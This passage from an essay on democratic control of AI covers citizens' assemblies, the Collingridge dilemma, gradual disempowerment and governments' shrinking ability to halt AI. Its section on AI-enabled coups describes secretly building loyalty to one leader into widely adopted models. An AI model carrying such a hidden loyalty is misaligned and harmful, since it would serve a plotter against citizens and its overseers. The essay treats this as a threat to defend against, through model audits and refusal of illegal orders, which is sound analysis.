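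The project had little lasting effect on Anthropic's products. When the company released Claude 3 in March 2024, it added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights. In January 2026 it published a new, much longer constitution, which its staff had written with comments from outside experts but no public vote.

OpenAI took a similar approach. Its co-founder Wojciech Zaremba told Tang, in a conversation that Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs published, that the company was considering how far a broader group of people could decide AI policy. In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic methods, in a programme that Landemore advised. In 2025 it asked about 1,000 people from various countries to judge chatbot answers, compared their views with its written rules for its models, and adopted some of the changes this suggested but rejected others.

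In all these cases the company chose the questions and kept the final decision. The questions were mostly about how a chatbot should behave, not whether to train a more powerful model or how quickly to release it. Chatbot behaviour matters to a billion users, and public input can correct the blind spots of a few hundred employees, but the companies gave up no power because they could ignore that input.

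In an article from Democracy Without Borders, Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas propose a stronger arrangement for OpenAI, in which a citizens' assembly drawn from around the world would either replace its appointed board members or be added to the board. OpenAI has done neither.

Landemore has since become more willing to rely on AI companies as organisers. In Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It’s Too Late*, she argues that their chief executives may be better placed than heads of government to run a global deliberation, because they could use their models to put the same question to hundreds of millions of people in a week. This would be cheap, but the company would write the questions, its model would conduct the interviews, and its staff would probably summarise the answers. Outsiders would need to control at least the questions and the summary before anyone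 could trust the result.

### A global assembly on the pace of AI

Landemore, Tang and Andrew Sorota proposed a global assembly in 2023, in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*. In September 2026, Landemore and Tang proposed that a citizens' assembly serve as a witness whom all the rivals in the AI race can believe. They see the race as a stag hunt, in which each rival will cooperate only if it expects the others to. Evaluators inside the companies would check what developers are doing, and the assembly would reflect humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and governments.

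The proposal sensibly has evaluators measure what a model can do and citizens judge how much risk is acceptable. A global assembly is also feasible. In 2021 organisers brought together 100 people, chosen by lottery from around the world, to discuss climate change online. They presented a declaration at that year's UN climate conference, though it had no visible effect on the negotiations.

The American and Chinese governments might not trust a global citizens' assembly. If seats were allocated by world population, an assembly of 1,000 would have about 170 members from China, 180 from India and 40 from the United States. American officials might dismiss a body with so few Americans. Members living in China would have reason to fear contradicting their government, so other countries could doubt their votes.

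The assembly would also have no way to punish a developer that raced ahead, which matters if the race is not a stag hunt. Developers could be embarrassed to refuse a limit that ordinary people from every region had endorsed, but embarrassment would do little to deter one that expected to gain a decisive military advantage.

One Project would give citizens much more power. Its Global AI Assembly would be part of a system in which the public sets the rules for AI, shares the wealth it creates and owns governing stakes in powerful AI companies. Governments would have to create most of this system by law, which depends on cooperation that is currently missing.

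Some people who worry about AI's dangers fear that a world assembly could do harm. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, a forum post, describes a hypothetical world assembly on climate in the early 1970s. Its members might have concluded that air pollution was urgent and climate change could wait, and governments might have cited that conclusion for decades. The author also doubts that AI safety would come up unprompted in most countries. Both problems are good reasons to hold assemblies repeatedly, so that later ones can overrule earlier ones.

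The Citizens' Track campaign wants the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments that first met in Geneva in July 2026, to make citizens' deliberation a regular part of its work. It also wants to link local "community assemblies" with global ones, according to Connected by Data's *A Citizens' Track on AI Governance*. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and groups in India, Uganda and Latin America.

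The campaign published a report around the Geneva meeting, sent recommendations at the end of July for the next dialogue, and held workshops in September to design a toolkit for local organisers. The Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* summarises the campaign's warning that AI policy made without the people it affects will lack legitimacy and risk a public backlash. The UN dialogue can't make binding rules, though, so even if the campaign fully succeeded, citizens would only gain a voice in a forum for discussion.

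### Who controls the agenda and the experts?

An assembly can be fair in every other way and still avoid the question its members care about most. Jessica Rhodes, a primary school worker in Snohomish County, wanted to discuss the environmental effects of data centres and complained that facilitators kept steering the group back to the assigned subject. Jillian Youngblood, the head of Civic Genius, replied that they had to concentrate on the council's question and on what the county controls. But the county does control land use, and less than three weeks after the final vote, its council imposed an emergency pause on data centres for at least six months (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council approves emergency data center moratorium*).

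Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to attach them as an appendix. A more reliable solution is to let citizens choose the subject. In the German-speaking part of Belgium, a permanent council of 24 residents chosen by lot has picked topics for temporary assemblies since 2019. It also checks what parliament does with the assemblies' proposals.

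Whoever chooses the experts can also influence the result. The speakers in Snohomish included Al Hleileh, chief executive of Civic Marketplace, which helps governments buy goods and services. His company also paid for the Greene Barrett article that praises the assembly. The former Norwegian prime minister spoke because she happened to be in town. No county employees spoke, although the members were writing rules for them. The county executive's office said it kept employees away to protect the assembly's independence, but Nehring thought including them would have been better.

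None of this shows that anyone rigged the evidence, and the recommendations do little to favour software companies. Organisers could still do better by having critics and supporters of AI agree on the speakers and letting members call their own witnesses. In January, The Herald reported that outside specialists would evaluate the Snohomish process. That should help, especially if they look at who spoke as well as how well the discussions went.

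### Is it worth the money and the time?

Most assemblies can only advise. The political scientist Lerman warns that new ways of involving the public can turn into largely symbolic exchanges that lead to no real reform. DemocracyNext cites a 2021 survey in France, Germany, Italy and Britain in which between 55% and 71% of people in each country thought governments should have to carry out an assembly's recommendations.

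The sampling problems are a good reason not to go that far, since a single vote in Snohomish would have changed the county's policy on jobs. Ireland found a better way to give an assembly influence, by having it do the detailed work and leaving the decision to the whole electorate. In 2017 an assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion, parliament put the question to a referendum, and in 2018 66% of voters agreed to lift the constitutional ban. Few AI rules could justify a referendum, but a government can at least promise to answer each recommendation in public by a fixed date.

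Cost is a weaker objection. Five foundations paid for the Snohomish assembly. New America's *Dollars for Democracy* (2025) lists the costs of similar assemblies on other subjects, including $450,000 for one on land use in Petaluma, California, and about $550,000 for one on merging two Canadian municipalities. At Petaluma's price, the Snohomish assembly would have cost about 50 cents per resident. The roughly $80 million that AI super PACs spent on the midterms could have paid for more than 170 such assemblies. But even a cheap assembly wastes money if officials ignore it, and they may be more inclined to listen if they have paid for it themselves. The Canadian municipalities and their province shared the cost of theirs after voters had backed the idea in a ballot.

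Slowness is a more serious problem, because AI can change a great deal while organisers are still inviting members. Snohomish took eleven months to go from the council's vote to the recommendations, although members met for only about 40 hours. A permanent body with trained facilitators and a list of willing residents could save much of that time. DemocracyNext suggests that slowing decisions down may even be useful, if it leaves time to consider safety. That is true only if officials are willing to wait for the result; otherwise the assembly reports on a decision they have already made, as Belgium's panel did.

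Assemblies are better suited to questions that stay the same as the technology changes. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, a forum post from August 2026, proposes that an assembly set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency. Officials could then act immediately without consulting 40 people, and another assembly could later examine whether they had stayed within the limits.

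## Will citizens keep the power to decide?

Belgium's citizens' panel met too late to change the EU's AI Act. But if it had met in 2019, its members would have known almost nothing about chatbots. This problem is called the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University in England and described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, factories, jobs and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

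Leaded petrol is a good example. A ban in 1923 would have cost drivers very little, but nobody had yet measured what small amounts of lead do to children. By the 1970s scientists had much better evidence, but most cars on the road used leaded petrol. Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies and policies that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong.

### Where AI stands in late 2026

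Each kind of harm from AI is at a different stage of the dilemma. The harm from sexual deepfakes is obvious, and recent laws address it. There is still little evidence on how AI affects jobs, and hardly any on whether it will weaken citizens politically. The difficulty of changing course also varies. South Korean schools gave up AI textbooks within months, but no one can recall an open-weight model after its release.

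In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei uses the Collingridge dilemma to explain why Anthropic had asked governments mainly for transparency laws. He writes that a stricter law in 2023 or 2024 might have targeted the wrong risks, as he had seen happen with Anthropic's own voluntary safety rules. He thinks that if a company fixes a rigid list of requirements in advance, requirements that matter very little can end up taking 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest dangers aren't on the list.

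By June he thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules, mainly because Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had shown how much damage AI could do in cyberattacks. He wants outside experts to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that failed, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

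He worries that legislators are too slow to keep up with AI. By June, AI was producing most of the software at the leading AI companies, though four years earlier it could hardly write one sensible line of code. Congress can take four years to pass one law. The EU is no faster. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT came out, and its rules for high-risk uses won't apply until December 2027.

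But governments can act quickly when they want to. China issued its chatbot rules within nine months of ChatGPT's release, and Taiwan's law on scam advertisements took effect about four months after its public consultation. Amodei also largely treats the speed of AI development as a given in this essay, although his company helps to set it. Three months later, he asked AI companies to slow down.

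### Why governments need their citizens

A slow government can hurry up, but it needs a reason to. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could remove much of the reason governments have to listen to ordinary people:

1. Governments respond to citizens partly because they need them to work, pay taxes and serve as officials and soldiers.
2. AI could do most of this work, and taxes on AI companies could replace taxes on wages.
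3. A government would then lose less by ignoring its citizens.
4. So citizens would have less influence, even if they could still vote.

The argument draws on the historian Charles Tilly, who thought European rulers granted rights partly because they needed taxes and recruits for their wars. Every modern democracy has had a government that needed its people's labour, so we don't know how well elections would work if the government didn't need it.

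Citizens could lose the power to decide without anyone planning it. A tax office might replace its inspectors with AI because it is cheaper, and an army might buy drones because its rival has them. Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild outcome, in which people are richer and safer than today and still vote, but politicians rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass and what existing laws mean. In their severe outcome, people struggle to afford food and land because AI-run businesses can pay more for the same resources.

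Sharing out the money would solve only part of the problem. In a passage that Drago quotes, Matthew Barnett, a founder of Mechanize, guessed that there is a one in three chance that wages will fall below what people need to survive within the next 20 years. Governments could pay everyone an income from taxes on AI, but people would then depend for their living on a government that no longer depended on them for revenue.

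### The comparison with oil states

Some governments already get much of their money from oil rather than from taxing their people's work. They gain little from educating their people, and many of these countries have poor citizens and rich rulers. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare a future AI economy to these oil states. They expect companies and governments to lose interest in people for the same reason once AI can do people's work.

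They also compare two oil states, Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both had resource income of a little over $8,000 a person each year between 1995 and 2014, and both had autocrats who had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog explain such differences by the threats that rulers face. Oman's sultan came to power during a rebellion, so he had good reason to buy support with clinics and schools.

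*Position*, the proposal to tax AI's tokens, is wrong to say that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. A government can look after people whose taxes it doesn't need. But Saudis and Omanis can't vote out their rulers, so the comparison with these countries is more worrying for political freedom than for income.

Norway is the best counterexample. It gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil, yet it is rich, democratic and generous to its citizens, and has saved over $300,000 per person in a public fund. Norway was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil. According to Drago and Laine, a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. This is encouraging for today's democracies, which would also have their institutions in place first.

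However, Norway still gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil and gas, and Norwegians still staff its hospitals, police and army. Its example suggests that a democracy can survive large oil and gas revenues, but Norway has never faced a situation in which nobody needs its people's work.

Political scientists also disagree about whether oil harms democracy. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found no such effect. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the harm began only in the 1970s, when governments took control of oil profits from foreign companies. If they are right, who receives the profits from AI matters a great deal. Private companies receive them now, so companies may become independent of the public before governments do.

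### Votes, courts and soldiers

The treatment of pensioners is a good reason to doubt that political power depends on work. Most pensioners no longer work, yet governments in rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. If everyone stopped working, politicians would still need votes to win office.

The reply is that pensioners live among workers. A government that abolished elections today would need millions of working people to put up with it, and many of them have retired parents and hope to retire themselves. The disagreement is therefore about what would happen if a government ignored an election or a court.

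In December 2024, South Korea's President Yoon declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Citizens blocked their way, many soldiers were slow to carry out their orders, and within hours the legislators met and voted to end martial law. The Constitutional Court later credited this to both the citizens and the reluctant soldiers and police. Machines sent in the soldiers' place would have hesitated only if somebody had designed them to.

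*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) raises a different doubt, that votes have never controlled economic power. It says that expecting democratic institutions to keep big technology companies and their AI in check is "simply delusional", because constitutions such as America's put private property beyond the reach of voters. This goes too far. American voters have elected governments that taxed large fortunes and broke up Standard Oil, and in November 2026 they stopped data centres that rich companies wanted. But the paper is right to warn that having elections doesn't prove citizens are in control.

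### How a few people could seize power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine a faster way for citizens to lose power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Seizing a country has always required many helpers, any of whom could refuse or warn others. AI could do the helpers' work. The danger is greatest if a leader can make military or government systems loyal to himself, if someone secretly builds such a loyalty into a model that others adopt, or if a small group has far better AI than everybody else.

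Unlike gradual disempowerment, an AI-enabled coup could happen while most people still had jobs. A plotter needs to automate only enough of the army and police, not the hospitals and shops. The defences are also more specific. Several independent teams can search a model for hidden loyalties, governments can spread access to the best systems across rival institutions, and developers can train military AI to refuse illegal orders.

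Amodei proposes similar protections. He suggests that a legal review panel or the courts might be able to switch off autonomous weapons, and that the government should be barred from using fully autonomous ones against its own people. He would also stop American agencies from buying personal data in bulk, because AI could infer nearly everyone's private opinions from it. He counts AI companies among the possible threats, and cites the East India Company, which acquired many of the powers of a state. But it would be unwise to let AI companies design these protections.

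### Will AI spread slowly?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect much less disruption. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, 2025), they say AI will most likely change society about as fast as earlier general-purpose technologies did. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan stresses the "big gap between models and products". Companies have to turn a model into a useful product, reorganise their work around it and satisfy regulators, and each step takes time.

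If so, governments will need human workers for a long time, and voters will have many elections in which to respond. Kapoor and Narayanan reported in May 2026 that the journalist Derek Thompson agreed with them about jobs, citing average economic growth and unemployment below 5%, though he was much more worried than they were about AI's dangers. In July, Narayanan said that he wasn't very worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, but that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity of that kind. In August, the two reported early evidence from two case studies that AI agents couldn't yet do open-ended AI research. Agents are improving so quickly that this finding may not hold for long.

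The slow spread of AI is a good reason to doubt that mass unemployment will arrive next year, but a weaker objection to the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, which is gradual by definition. A slow spread gives citizens time to organise, as Jedlička expects them to, but it could also mean that no single step seems worth resisting.

Companies' slow adoption of AI offers little protection against a coup. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that criminals can use AI without waiting for companies to adopt it. The same is true of a general. To deal with misuse, they recommend resilience, which means strengthening society's defences in many places instead of trying to keep dangerous models out of everyone's hands. They warn that emergency measures often restrict innocent people and bypass normal democratic procedures. A government that acquired sweeping powers to protect people from AI could become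 the danger that Davidson and his colleagues describe.

### Could AI make citizens stronger?

*Rules Before Oracles* (2026) argues that ancient Athens could govern itself through its citizens because they had time for it, while modern voters elect representatives partly because they have jobs. If AI did more of the work, people could spend more time on public affairs. The paper presents this as a hope rather than a prediction, because freed time "goes wherever the surrounding institutions send it". Athenian citizens had free time partly because enslaved people worked for them. The citizens were also the city's soldiers and rowers, which gave them the kind of leverage that AI might take away.

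AI could also help people use the powers they already have. A tenant could get a good explanation of a planning law in minutes, and a local newspaper could search thousands of government contracts for signs of corruption. Amodei suggests that anyone facing action by the government should have a right to AI at least as capable as the government's own. This would help in a benefits appeal or a tax dispute, where officials usually know far more than the claimant or taxpayer.

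But a police force can use the same models to read every protester's messages. Whether AI strengthens citizens on balance will probably depend on who gets the best systems and whether citizens can trust the ones they use. An adviser that a company controls could favour the company over the citizen in important decisions.

### How governments could lose control of AI

Citizens also need a government that is able to carry out their wishes. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, examines how governments could lose the ability to halt or slow AI development if they later decided to. This is Peter Barnett of MIRI, not Matthew Barnett of Mechanize. He lists 15 developments that would make restraint harder. He considers five of them almost impossible to reverse, six difficult and four reversible. Here are some of each:

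| Development | Can governments reverse it? |
|---|---|
| Better algorithms let people train dangerous models on fewer chips | Almost impossible |
| Somebody trains or releases a dangerous model | Almost impossible |
| Chips spread to so many places that officials can't find them | Difficult |
| Society comes to depend on AI | Difficult |
| AI companies gain political influence | Yes |
| Rival countries refuse inspections | Yes |

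The main reason is that a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run. The files of the largest open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. If a company said it had deleted a dangerous model, other countries could not be sure that the company had kept no copy.

Better algorithms make slow legislation a bigger problem. Peter Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given AI ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a law limiting computing power took three years to pass, developers might by then need only 1/27 (3³) to 1/216,000 (60³) of the original power to build an equally capable model, so the limit would already be far too high. Because the range is so wide, nobody can say when such limits will stop working, and Barnett thinks governments may notice only after they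 have.

He therefore wants them to take steps now that he considers fairly cheap and that would not halt AI development. They would track advanced chips, keep chip manufacturing in a few places, require AI companies to report dangerous abilities, and fund research on ways to check what chips are doing.

Some of these steps could weaken citizens while strengthening their governments. Peter Barnett wants small customers to rent computing power from large data centres instead of buying chips, so that officials have fewer places to watch. Drago and Laine instead want AI in the hands of as many people as possible, because they fear that a few companies or governments will monopolise it. Even perfect control of a country's chips would not guarantee its citizens any control over their government. States that track chips will need courts and independent inspectors to oversee the people who do the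 tracking.

Peter Barnett may also be too optimistic about politics. He classes the influence of AI companies as reversible, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies can use their wealth to win favourable laws and then use those laws to become wealthier. Voters would have to break that cycle while they still had the power to do so.

### Which decisions can't wait?

Waiting is useful if people will learn something and still be able to act on it. *Radical Optionality* makes this the basis of AI policy, on the grounds that experts disagree about what AI will become but that delay has risks of its own. A simple calculation shows when it is better to act early. Suppose a rule would cost *C* and would completely prevent a harm of size *H*. The chance that the danger is real is *p*. If the government waits, it will find out for certain, but there is a chance *d* that the rule will no longer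 work by then. Acting now costs *C*, while the average cost of waiting is

*p* × [(1 − *d*) × *C* + *d* × *H*]

Here are three examples with invented numbers and a harm of 100:

| Rule | Cost | Chance that the danger is real | Act now if the chance of losing the option is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap precaution | 2 | 10% | Above 18% |
| Expensive halt | 20 | 10% | Never high enough |
| Expensive halt | 20 | 50% | Above 25% |

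Cheap precautions are therefore often worth taking against dangers that will probably never appear, but an expensive halt needs much stronger evidence. Much of the disagreement between Peter Barnett and the Princeton authors is about these numbers, especially how likely the danger is to be real and how much the precautions would cost.

By this test, limits on automated police and armies are among the most urgent decisions. Such limits disrupt little while these forces are rare, but whoever controls a large automated force may be able to resist them later. Checks on hidden loyalties and rules on who may release the files of a model with dangerous abilities are urgent for the same reasons.

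Governments can leave the details of safety tests until they know more, because what engineers need to test keeps changing. They also don't yet have to set the size of a basic income or decide how many hours a week pupils may spend with an AI tutor. In the meantime, they can collect better figures on jobs and write expiry dates into new laws so that legislators have to reconsider them.

Taxes are harder to classify. *Position* argues that governments must tax AI before they lose the incentive to look after their people. But a government that had lost the incentive could repeal the tax or keep the money. Alaska has paid its residents a very popular yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, but the governor cut it by about half in 2016 when the state ran short of money. An early law can create a habit that politicians find hard to break, but it can't guarantee that they will keep paying.

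### Signs to watch

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people still have, and Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In rich countries, corporate taxes made up an average of 11.5% of government revenue in 2022. If taxes on AI companies pushed that share towards the level seen in oil states, it would be an early warning that citizens may be losing influence.

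| What to watch | A bad sign | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government revenue | Taxes on AI companies replace taxes on people | Income and payroll taxes supplied about 84% of US federal revenue in 2024 |
| Police and armies | Machines replace people who could refuse an order | People still make up nearly all of both |
| Elections | Governments ignore clear results that AI companies dislike | Voters won nearly all the local votes on data centres |
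| Laws | People can't understand them without AI | Nobody has a good measure |

The falling labour share is a less useful sign than it may seem, because the fall began long before modern AI and has many other causes. Public anger is also an ambiguous sign. Amodei calls it democratic accountability working as it should, but it matters little if it doesn't change policy.

Most current signs are reassuring, but they come from a world in which governments still need workers. The most informative cases will be places where that need has already weakened. Loudoun County in Virginia, for example, has the world's largest cluster of data centres, which employ few people but provide roughly a third of the county's revenue, much as oil does in Norway. Yet in March 2025, after years of complaints from residents, the county board ended the automatic right to build data centres in areas zoned for them,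 so new ones now need its approval after a public hearing. This suggests that money alone does not determine whom officials listen to.
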